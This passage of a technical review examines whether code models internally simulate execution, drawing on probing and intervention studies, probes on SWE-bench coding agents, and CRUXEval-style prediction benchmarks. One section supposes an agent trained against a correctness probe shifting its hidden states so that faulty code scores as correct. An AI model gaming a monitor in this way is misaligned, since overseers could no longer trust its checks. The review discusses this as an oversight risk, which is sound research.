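| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
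| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe is less accurate under the altered meanings, but the gap is smaller with the two-layer network than with the linear probe. It shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7 for the flipped meanings and from 10.1 to 6.2 for the adversarial ones. The two-layer network recovers states under the flipped meanings with 80.6% accuracy, although the model never trained on that language, so its 82.3% accuracy on the real language cannot measure how much simulation the model does. The 1.7-point gap can't measure this either, because the flipped path mirrors the real one away from obstacles, and a capable probe could read the real position and reflect it.

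The adversarial version has a different weakness. Two of the five commands turn the robot in the real language, but four do in the adversarial one. The robot's direction may therefore be harder to predict in the adversarial language, even for a probe that works from a plain list of commands.

The final grids are a further complication because they come before the program in the text and show where the robot ends up under the real meanings. A model could copy that information into its hidden states without following any commands, which would help the original probe but not the altered ones. In one version of the experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and gave the model the correct programs to read. The two-layer network then scored 63.8% for the real meanings, 63.7% for the flipped ones and 51.3% for the adversarial ones. However, the model had never seen empty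 final grids in training, which may have disrupted its hidden states, and the linear probe kept a small flip advantage that grew as the model improved. The control is evidence against the idea that the hidden states hold only the starting grids and a list of commands, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that they hold only those and the final grids.

### In what sense this is abstract interpretation

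Jin and Rinard write that tracing the three features is "formally equivalent to performing an abstract interpretation of the program". The claim has some merit, because direction, position and obstacle together form an abstract description that many full grids fit. The sequence of these descriptions along a run is an abstract version of the execution trace, so hidden states that encoded it correctly would encode the result of an abstract interpretation.

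But a probe returns a single prediction, and a wrong prediction excludes the true state, so even a very accurate probe does not meet the soundness condition.

The probes' correct answers also differ from a sound analyser's descriptions because they came from running each program on known grids. An analyser that kept only the three features would have less information. Suppose the robot faces north with nothing ahead and moves one square. The features don't record what lies two squares north of the start, so the analyser must allow for both an obstacle and a clear path. If the next command is `move` again, it must allow for two positions. The probe's target is a single position because it describes one run on one grid, so a correct reading is more like a test result than a proof.

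### Following a variable back to its value

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a simpler language and went further in showing how the model gets its answers. Each of their programs has sixteen assignments and a final query. This is a shortened example:

```
k = 2
b = 7
j = k
q = b
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, which the model can find by following w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The lines about b and q are distractors. The chains in the training programs had one to four links. The model, a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained on 450,000 such programs.

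Learning again went through three stages. At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the model began answering with the number on the first line. This shortcut worked because the program generator tended to put, near the top of the program, the number at the root of a long chain. Much later in training, accuracy rose from 56% to 99%, and it ended above 99.9%. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same stages.

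To find out how the final model worked, the researchers used *interchange interventions*. Applied to the program above, the method is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original program, where the answer is 2.
2. Run it on a copy in which the first line reads `k = 5`.
3. Run the original again, but at one chosen layer and token replace the hidden state with the one from the altered copy.
4. See whether the answer changes to 5.

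If it does, the hidden state at that place carries the value that determines the answer. Repeating the test for every layer and token shows the route the value takes. In most programs whose answer was not on the first line, the value moved down the chain through the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments, mostly in layers 6 to 9, and reached the query near the end of the network. In four-link chains the researchers could not trace the value past the second line, so their account of the hardest programs is incomplete.

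They also swapped only small parts of the hidden states. Ten directions in the space of hidden states appeared to encode numbers, and 26 appeared to encode variable names. Swapping only the components along those directions changed the model's answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names.

The interventions also showed that the model had kept its early shortcut and added the general method on top. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program after the first layer. The shortcut couldn't be detected from the test score, which was above 99.9% on familiar programs, but it affected accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The model handled chains of up to 13 links with high accuracy when the answer was below the first line, though it had trained on at most four. If the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs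 with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17.

### What intervention shows that probing does not

Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the value of every variable at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for 30.87% of the assigned variables, and the complete program state only 8.90% of the time. These scores understate how well the model tracks its variables, since the interventions had already found values on which its answers depend. The scores are probably low because the model stores each value at the line that uses it and never stores the full state in one place.

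*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that when a name comes before its value, the hidden state at the name cannot encode the value, because this kind of transformer computes each hidden state only from the text up to that point. Later layers can still use that hidden state as an address to find the value. If a probe fails to find a value in a hidden state, that therefore does not prove that the state plays no part in the computation.

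A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. The control in the Karel study changed the probe's labels but not the model's hidden states, so Jin and Rinard did not test whether replacing the encoded position would make the model write a different command. The same uncertainty affects larger models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe on executed code could not separate what the model holds from what the prompt already shows.

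Interventions can locate a mechanism in larger models too. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave similar chains to thirteen pretrained models, which could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The researchers then trained 65,537 added parameters at one layer of the open model Qwen3-8B, keeping its original weights fixed. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. When they blocked attention in the middle layers from each line to the line it refers to, accuracy on chains of six to twelve lines fell back to chance. Blocking it in later layers lowered accuracy by at most two points. The original layers could evidently already perform most of the computation needed to follow the chains, though they did not do so by default. Testing a model's default answers can therefore underestimate what it could do after a small amount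 of training.

### One model, short programs, no loops

The programs in the Karel and variable-binding studies run once from top to bottom. The Karel programs act on an 8×8 grid, and the variable-binding programs use ten digits. A sound verifier needs no loop invariants for such programs, so neither study tests whether a model can guess them, which is the task where a good guess would help a verifier most.

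Each study also examines a single trained model, and another model might work differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained many transformers to report the order of three or five objects after each of a series of rearrangements. The models learned one of two mechanisms, and the order of the training data alone could determine which. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which covers 100 rearrangements in about seven layers. The researchers found no sign that any model worked through the rearrangements one at a time. One of the mechanisms first used a shortcut to rule out half of the possible orders, and models that learned it generally did less well on long sequences. With either mechanism, accuracy dropped steeply once sequences were somewhat longer than the training length of 100.

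A model's internal simulation therefore need not resemble an execution trace, because the model can reach the right final state without representing most of the intermediate states that a person would look for, with or without a probe.

Those transformers were trained with the correct order given after every step, which ordinary code does not supply. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) used recorded Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and an occasional `print` reveals part of the result. A 280-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on these sessions did not learn to track the variables. A recurrent network of the same size, a version of DeltaNet with a wider range of internal updates, learned to track them perfectly and continued to work on sequences longer than those in training. Given the complexity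 results, this difference is expected for swaps. The Karel transformer succeeded without any intermediate states in its training text, but its programs had at most ten commands.

Siems and colleagues also consider branches whose outcome is hidden from the model, such as `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`. After this line there are two possible states, and a predictor has to keep a probability for each until something is printed. They show that the natural way for a linear recurrent network such as DeltaNet to store these probabilities fails for some sequences, because the stored numbers shrink exponentially. A sound analyser would keep both states without needing probabilities.

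A model can handle visible branches and recursion more easily if it writes out its steps. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed MicroPy, a small language with conditionals, recursion and changeable data that can in principle express any computation. They trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer from scratch on steps from randomly generated programs, then tested it on human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for small logic puzzles. It made no errors in 252 programs. The longest took 7,552 steps, while no training program took more than 128.

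This is explicit simulation, and the set-up makes each step easy. The model looks up one definition or value, or simplifies one expression. Ordinary software then applies the step and deletes finished work so that the input never exceeds 4,096 tokens. The training generator was designed to cover every kind of step. The result is still impressive, because a learned simulator might well make errors over thousands of steps.

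This result is still not a guarantee. The tests contained 224,708 steps. Even if these were a random sample of the steps the model will face, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as one in about 75,000 steps. At that rate, about one in ten runs of 7,552 steps would contain an error. The experiment also used only one training run and one small language, and Xu and colleagues do not recommend the model as a substitute for a verified interpreter.

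Each MicroPy run also covers a single input, and the multiplication tests used numbers of only two to ten bits. Xu and colleagues leave for future work the problem of reasoning about programs without executing them.

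## Probes of working code models and coding agents

The models programmers use are much larger than those in the Karel and variable-binding studies, and outsiders mostly cannot inspect the code they were trained on, so a successful probe is harder to interpret. The probe may be detecting information about execution, such as the type or value of a variable. It may instead be detecting how likely the code is to be correct, which a model could estimate from the difficulty of the task or the style of the code without tracing its execution. Both could help a reviewer, but only information about execution counts as learned simulation.

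The UK AI Security Institute argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee it. Any additional way to check a model's work is therefore valuable. Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, so the studies below use open models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

### Types and computed values

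A type, such as "whole number" or "list of strings", describes a set of values, much as an interval does in abstract interpretation. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, tested whether two code models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama, keep track of types. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Each program defines two functions and calls one of them, with part of the function's name missing:

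```
def f_a(x):
    return x - 1

def f_b(items):
    return len(items)

count = 41
y = f_?(count)
```

The missing letter must be "a", because `count` is a number and `len` needs a list. Linear probes used the hidden state at the gap to predict the type of the argument, the type of the result, and the right function. Gorgone and Carcassi report *selectivity*, which is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of an identical probe trained on random labels. These are the scores for Python without annotations:

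| Prediction | Highest possible selectivity | CodeLlama | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument (eight options) | 87.5 | 84 | 85 |
| Type of the result (eight options) | 87.5 | 44 | 40 |
| Right function (two options) | 50 | 12 | 4 |

The probes are nearly perfect on the argument, whose type is usually easy to see from the line that sets it. They score about half as high on the result's type, which requires working out which function accepts the argument and what that function returns. On the choice of function, they are close to guessing. In Java, where the text states the types, the probes do far better on both the result (83 to 91) and the function (47 to 50). Most of what they recover is therefore either written in the program or easily inferred from it.

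Python and Java seem to share some of the representation. A probe trained only on unannotated Python reached a selectivity of 73 on the argument type in SantaCoder and 47 in CodeLlama when applied to Java. Giving variables names that contradicted their types, such as `var_str` for a number, lowered selectivity on unannotated Python from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. Such names would not affect a type checker, which ignores variable names.

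Types usually stay the same while a program runs, so values are a better test of simulation. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. They examined the hidden state at the end of the prompt in two ways:

1. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the answer.
2. They copied the same hidden state into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation.

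The probe usually found the answer well before the model could use it. When both methods succeeded at some layer, the average gap was 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Some of this gap may be luck, because using a new probe at each layer gives many chances to guess one of ten digits correctly. The main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row, although neighbouring layers are similar enough that a lucky guess could repeat.

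Their interventions provide stronger evidence. In some programs, the right answer became usable in the middle of the network, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one. Putting the earlier hidden state back at a later layer restored the right answer in 47.8% of these cases on average, so the state held information the model could use. But the simulation was much less reliable for nested function calls. The right answer became usable and survived to the output in 61.1% of programs with one function call and 2.5% of programs with three nested calls.

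A probe can recover a value that the model got wrong, but reading the model's internal states may not be necessary to find it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* describes six models that followed a variable through Python programs. When a model gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random pick from the candidates in the prompt. For all six models, however, the probe did no better than the scores the model assigned to the possible answers. In CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions, the hidden states at the point of answering revealed a function's input, which is in the prompt, at 12.7 to 16.0 times the chance rate, but revealed its output, which the model has to compute, at only 2.7 to 5.1 times.

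### A direction for correctness

A reviewer cares less about a variable's value than about whether the whole program is right. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a single direction in the space of hidden states that separates right programs from wrong ones. The method works as follows:

1. Take a task's reference solution and an attempt by a language model that fails the tests.
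2. Give each program to the model being probed, along with the task, and record the hidden state at the last token in every layer.
3. Subtract one hidden state from the other, repeat this for a few dozen tasks at most, and find the axis along which the differences vary most.
4. Use a second set of tasks to choose the layer whose axis best separates right from wrong.
5. Score a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that axis.

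If each hidden state had only two numbers, the direction might be (2, 1). A program with hidden state (3, 1) would score 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 and one with hidden state (1, 2) would score 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, so the method would prefer the first.

Each task in the test had four candidate programs, one of them correct. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench, the highest accuracies ranged from 41% to 63%, compared with 25% for guessing. The method also did better than choosing programs by the models' stated confidence or by the probabilities they assigned to the code. On BigCodeBench, the most probable program was correct only 5% to 6% of the time.

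That is far worse than guessing, probably because of a flaw that affects the whole test. The right candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the wrong ones were always written by language models, whose style is probably more predictable to other language models. A direction that only recognised machine-written code could therefore pick the right program without judging correctness.

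A second experiment by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues avoids this problem because it ranks several solutions that all come from language models. On HumanEval, the top-ranked solutions solved 21.3% more tasks on average than the model's direct answers, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a ranker trained for the purpose. On BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1%, but picking a solution at random already gained 32.5%. The direction contains some information about correctness, though less than the four-candidate test suggests.

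In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) also compared correct and incorrect solutions from the same model. Their classifier, which used the model's hidden states, was up to 20% more accurate than classifiers that used only the program's text. But no single combination of layer and token position works best for every model. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) got their best results from the last token of the whole response in two models and from the last token of the code in a third.

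### 576 ways to find the direction

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up study, tested how much the result depends on such choices. It compared 576 configurations, which varied the model, the benchmark, the training pairs, the prompt wording, the tokens that supplied the hidden state, and the method for computing the direction. The only choice that did better on both benchmarks was subtracting the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct programs, which generally beat the original search for the axis of greatest variation.

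Other choices helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. With a neutral prompt, averaging the hidden states over the response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75% and averaging gave 50% to 64%. Results can therefore exceed the original range of 41% to 63%, but a user would need tested examples of the right kind to find a configuration that works.

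The researchers also suspected that irrelevant differences between the paired programs, such as variable names or the choice between a loop and a one-line expression, were adding noise to the direction. To remove these differences, they made each wrong program by introducing one small bug into the right one, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept only those that failed the tests. The table compares directions from different training pairs on the four-candidate test, averaged over models and the remaining choices.

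| Training pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions and failed attempts from MBPP+, a set of beginners' problems | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Simple tasks and solutions written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Reference solutions and copies with one bug, from the same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |

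Using pairs of programs that differ only by a bug did not help. The resulting direction separated new pairs of this artificial kind with 83.3% accuracy, but it did worse than guessing on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging independent attempts.

Another possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that the direction reflects how natural the code looks. A program and its damaged copy have the same author, so training on such pairs can't produce a direction that detects machine-written code. It might produce one that detects odd-looking code, because a random edit often leaves something unnatural behind. The wrong candidates on BigCodeBench are fluent programs by strong models, so a preference for natural-looking code would favour them. The 47.6% on HumanEval is more encouraging,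 since it is well above chance and authorship can't have shaped the direction. But the wrong programs there came from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

None of these directions shows what a program returns or which line is wrong. A model could produce these directions by simulating the program or by recognising patterns that often accompany bugs.

### Forecasts made before any code exists

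In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the model solved 40.1% at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted with an AUC of 0.881 which problems it would solve. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden state, the probe's AUC was still 0.842.

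Length is a crude measure of difficulty, however, and the problems ranged from easy to hard. Suppose a model attempts 300 problems with these results:

| Difficulty | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 70 |
| Hard | 10 | 90 |

A probe that detected only these three levels would have an AUC of 0.82. The numbers are invented, but the overall success rate of 40% matches the study. Di Cicco did not control for difficulty. Di Cicco also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so the study's probe may partly have detected which problems need long answers.

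The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a problem. If six of ten attempts are right and four are wrong, all ten get the same score, so the score can't reflect how a particular program behaves. The probe predicts how well this model will do on this problem, and perhaps detects a plan the model has already formed. Such a prediction could help decide which tasks to send to a stronger model or a human, but a reviewer can't use it to determine which of two finished programs for the same problem has the bug.

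Testing the probe on problems of equal difficulty would show whether it detects more than difficulty. Comparing it with a baseline built from other models' success rates on the same problems would also help show this, because those rates reflect how hard each problem is.

### Probes on coding agents

Coding agents work for dozens of steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. Researchers usually take tasks for them from SWE-bench, which *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) calls the de facto standard. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects (*Beyond Resolution Rates*, 2026), and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that involve several files. An agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. This measure is imperfect because a change can pass permissive tests and still miss what the developers wanted (*What Resolve Rate Hides*, 2026).

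In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by agents based on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the 500 Verified and 731 Pro tasks. They saved the code after each edit and checked four of its properties. They trained linear probes to predict these properties from hidden states recorded throughout the run, and tested the probes on tasks not used for training. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

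| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| It passes all the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| It fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The score for compiling code on Pro probably has little to do with the code's structure. A probe on Laguna's first layer, which has done little computation, already reached 0.76. Pro tasks use several programming languages, so the probe may mainly have recognised languages in which compilation often fails. By contrast, the scores for passing tests rise from about 0.6 at the first layer to as much as 0.83 in the middle of the network. Probes for full and partial test success still reached 0.63 to 0.78 when Silva and colleagues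 trained them on one benchmark and tested them on the other.

#### Could the probe be reading test results?

A probe could rely on earlier text without detecting anything about the program itself, because a hidden state draws on all the text so far, including the output of any tests the agent has run. For example, the probe could use a terminal report of two failures from three steps ago, or the agent's statement that everything works. SWE-bench withholds the tests that check the fix, but the agent can run the project's existing tests and write its own. The existing tests are directly relevant to the last row of the table, which concerns tests that used to pass.

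The study's only control is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored about 0.50. This shows that the probes did not score well merely by fitting random patterns, but not where the information came from. A classifier trained on the visible text of the run would be a better comparison. Another would use only the steps between an edit and the next test run, before results for the new code exist.

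The probe may also have detected whether the agent has edited anything yet. A SWE-bench task starts with code that fails the relevant tests, so nearly every hidden state from before the first edit has the label "failing". For example, if the code failed in all of 50 hidden states from before the first edit and passed in 25 of 50 from after it, a probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit would have an AUC of 0.83. The real proportions will differ, but this effect and differences in task difficulty could together account for much of the reported score.

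#### Twenty-five steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC fell from 0.77 for the current code to about 0.55 for code 25 steps ahead on Verified, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on Pro. The researchers call how far ahead prediction succeeds the agent's *latent programming horizon*, and suggest that the agent represents programs it has not yet written.

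But code often stays the same for that long. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits. If an agent edits the code only at steps 20 and 48, a probe that predicts at step 22 whether the code will pass at step 47 is predicting a property of code that already exists. The Karel study compared its probes with a baseline that assumes nothing changes, and most of the probes failed to beat it. Silva and colleagues made no such comparison. The horizon may also reflect task difficulty, since agents eventually solve easy tasks more often, and a probe could detect an easy task from the first step. A stronger test would use only cases where an edit changes the outcome, and compare runs on the same task.

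The study shows that an agent's hidden states contain useful information about success, but not that the agent simulates its code. Silva and colleagues say they have not tested whether the agent uses this information.

### What a fallible flag is worth

A reviewer can use a probe without knowing where its signal comes from. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a probe flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones.

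| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

If a team has time to examine only 260 programs, the flagged ones contain 80 of the faults, while a random selection would contain about 26. This large gain takes very little computation because the model produces the hidden states anyway. The flags could guide a sound tool in the same way.

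But 20 of the 740 programs that passed are still faulty, and the probe doesn't indicate which ones. This 2.7% fault rate may be acceptable for internal scripts but not for a payment system. The probe's results don't prove that any of the 1,000 programs is correct or faulty, including the 720 correct ones that passed.

These detection rates are also slightly generous. They correspond to an AUC of about 0.88, as in Di Cicco's study, if the scores of faulty and correct programs follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.83, the best result for agents that pass their tests, the probe would flag about 75% of faulty programs and 25% of correct ones. Flags also become less useful as faults become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were faulty, a probe with the original detection rates would flag 206 programs, of which only 8, or about one in 26, would be faulty.

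### When training changes the model

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and developers update their models often. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed an open model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using a probe that detected which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training. A probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from the mismatch between the old probe and the updated model. A team that relies on a probe would need new labelled examples after each update, and for code correctness those labels come from running tests.

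That training did not encourage the model to mislead the probe. A developer would create more of an incentive to do so by rewarding an agent for code that a probe rates as correct. The agent could earn more reward by writing better code or by shifting its hidden states so that faulty code scores higher, and the reward alone would not distinguish between the two. The resubmission problem from the theory of fallible checks would then apply inside the model, because training would reinforce whatever the probe wrongly rates as correct.

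None of these studies trained a model against its own probe, so they provide no evidence that a probe would remain accurate under such training. Keeping the probe's scores out of the reward would remove the direct pressure, but some indirect pressure would remain if developers used the scores to choose which runs to train on or which version of a model to release.

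## Tests of how well models predict execution

The most direct way to measure learned simulation is to give a model a program and an input, ask what the program returns, and compare the answer with a real run. This requires no access to hidden states, so it works with commercial models too. The standard test is CRUXEval, which Alex Gu, Baptiste Rozière and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and written by a language model. One task is to predict a function's output for a given input, and the other is to find an input that produces a given output.

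In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, predict CRUXEval outputs without writing out any steps, and it got 71% right. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have since reached 99%, so the original output task no longer separates the best models. But CRUXEval has been public for two years, so the models' training data may include some of the answers.

### Changing the inputs and the code

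In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models still predict correctly after small changes to CRUXEval. This is an invented function of the same kind:

```
def f(items, k):
    items.sort()
    return items[k]
```

The researchers changed inputs automatically, using rules suited to each type of value. For example, `f([3, 1, 2], 1)`, which returns 2, might become `f([3, 5, 2], 1)`, which returns 3. For each of 684 functions, they obtained ten new inputs that ran without an error.

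In separate tests, they kept the original inputs but rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or inserting dead code. They also gave the variables names that were common in popular Python projects but unrelated to the function.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Changed inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
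| Programs right on every input | 56.1% | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| Rewritten code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2's errors on the changed inputs were concentrated in certain programs. It was right on all ten inputs for 56% of programs, compared with the roughly 10% (0.796¹⁰) expected if its errors were spread evenly. Checking a model's predictions on a few inputs should therefore give some idea of how well it will do on similar inputs to the same program.

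### Reasoning on or off

Spiess and colleagues used each commercial model's default settings, because developers often do. The default reasoning effort is "none" for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Using GPT-5.2*), "high" for Gemini 3 Pro (Google, *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*) and "medium" for GPT-5 Nano (according to a developer's test of the settings, *GPT-5 の Reasoning.effort に何が指定できるか?*). The prompt told the models to output only the answer.

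GPT-5.2 therefore had to work out the answer almost entirely in its hidden states, while the other two could first write out steps that the user doesn't see. This probably explains why the small GPT-5 Nano beat the flagship GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues were surprised by that result and suggest that compression may have made the smaller model more robust. The table is a poor guide to which model predicts execution best, but it does provide an estimate of how far internal simulation can go on short functions, and that estimate, 80%, is quite high.

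GPT-5.2's 99.1% is harder to explain. The model scored 76% to 80% after every change to the inputs or the code, and 76% on the original inputs when the researchers added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt. Memorised answers could explain the 99.1%, but a few extra sentences in the prompt shouldn't remove all of that advantage. A difference in settings between runs would also explain the gap. Either way, 76% to 80% is the better estimate of how well GPT-5.2 predicts the execution of short functions without reasoning.

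### Following the code or its description

Names and comments describe what code is supposed to do, and a model can often guess the output from them. But buggy code does something other than what they describe, so a model that relies on them will tend to miss the bug.

Lam and colleagues measured this reliance in 17 models, using 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with human-written solutions. They replaced informative names with placeholders, inserted dead code, and added comments or print statements that contradicted the program. For the function above, one such comment might read "The list keeps its original order." These changes don't affect what a function returns, but accuracy fell by 23.2% on average. It still fell by 13.8% when the models wrote out their steps.

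An earlier version of the study breaks the losses down by type. Misleading comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average, and misleading print statements by 13.3. Replacing names lowered it by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where the functions are all called `f`, but by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where the names are informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, two of the most accurate models on the original questions, each lost more than 16 points there. Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which mostly lost less accuracy. But plausible false hints made them use two to three times as many tokens, and one of them, QwQ-32B, sometimes repeated the same reasoning while trying to reconcile the hint with the code.

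These models are now old. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 98.4% after renaming suggests that reasoning removes most of the dependence on names, at least in short functions, though Spiess and colleagues did not test misleading comments. Comments in AI-written code call for particular caution because the model that wrote the code usually wrote them too, and they describe the code's intended behavior. A reviewer can easily remove them before asking for a prediction, without changing the program's behavior.

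Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, looked for a different habit, assuming that symbols have their usual meanings. Each prompt contained the grammar and formal rules of a small C-like language, followed by a program. The model had to decide whether the program would run or stop with an error and, if there was an error, name the rule the program broke. The researchers made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs, with one error per copy, such as a division by zero or an undeclared variable.

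They then changed the language. In one version, familiar operators swapped meanings, so `*` meant division and `3045 * 0` was an error. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators and keywords. The supplied rules defined the new meanings in both versions. These scores are for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest models in the study, with one of the two rule formats. Guessing would score about 17%.

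| Programs | Median length | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 lines | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Translated by a language model | 106 lines | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Randomly generated | 786 lines | 89% | 58% | 68% |

On short programs the model applied the rules for new symbols almost perfectly, so it could follow supplied rules that didn't conflict with a symbol's usual meaning. When the meanings of familiar symbols were swapped, its accuracy fell by 22 points. Division by zero accounts for a sixth of the cases, so a model that kept treating `*` as multiplication and missed nearly all of those would lose about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on this error fell. But most of the other models did worse with new symbols than with swapped ones, so they had trouble applying unfamiliar rules even when the symbols had no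 usual meaning to conflict with.

Real languages differ in similar ways. Integer division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python and −3 in C, and a model trained on more code in one language could easily apply that language's rule to the other.

The study covers only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Its task also requires less simulation than the title suggests, because some of the errors, such as a `break` outside any loop, are visible in the program's text. Still, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B declared a faulty program valid in 695 of its 822 mistakes on the translated programs, which is worrying for verification.

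### Test failures in real repositories

CRUXEval uses self-contained functions, but most real code depends on a surrounding library. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, built 435 cases from SWE-bench Verified. They chose tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and ran them on both versions of the code. Each model then predicted whether a test would pass, how much memory and time it would use, and which functions and lines would use the most. The prompt included all the library code the test would execute, which is more help than a reviewer would normally have.

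The study scores the pass-or-fail predictions by F1, which combines two measures. Suppose 10 of 20 tests fail, and a model predicts five failures, four of them correctly. Its *precision*, the share of predicted failures that are real, is 4/5 = 0.8. Its *recall*, the share of real failures that it predicted, is 4/10 = 0.4. F1 is

2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.53,

which is below the ordinary average of 0.6 because F1 gives more weight to the lower of the two.

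| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

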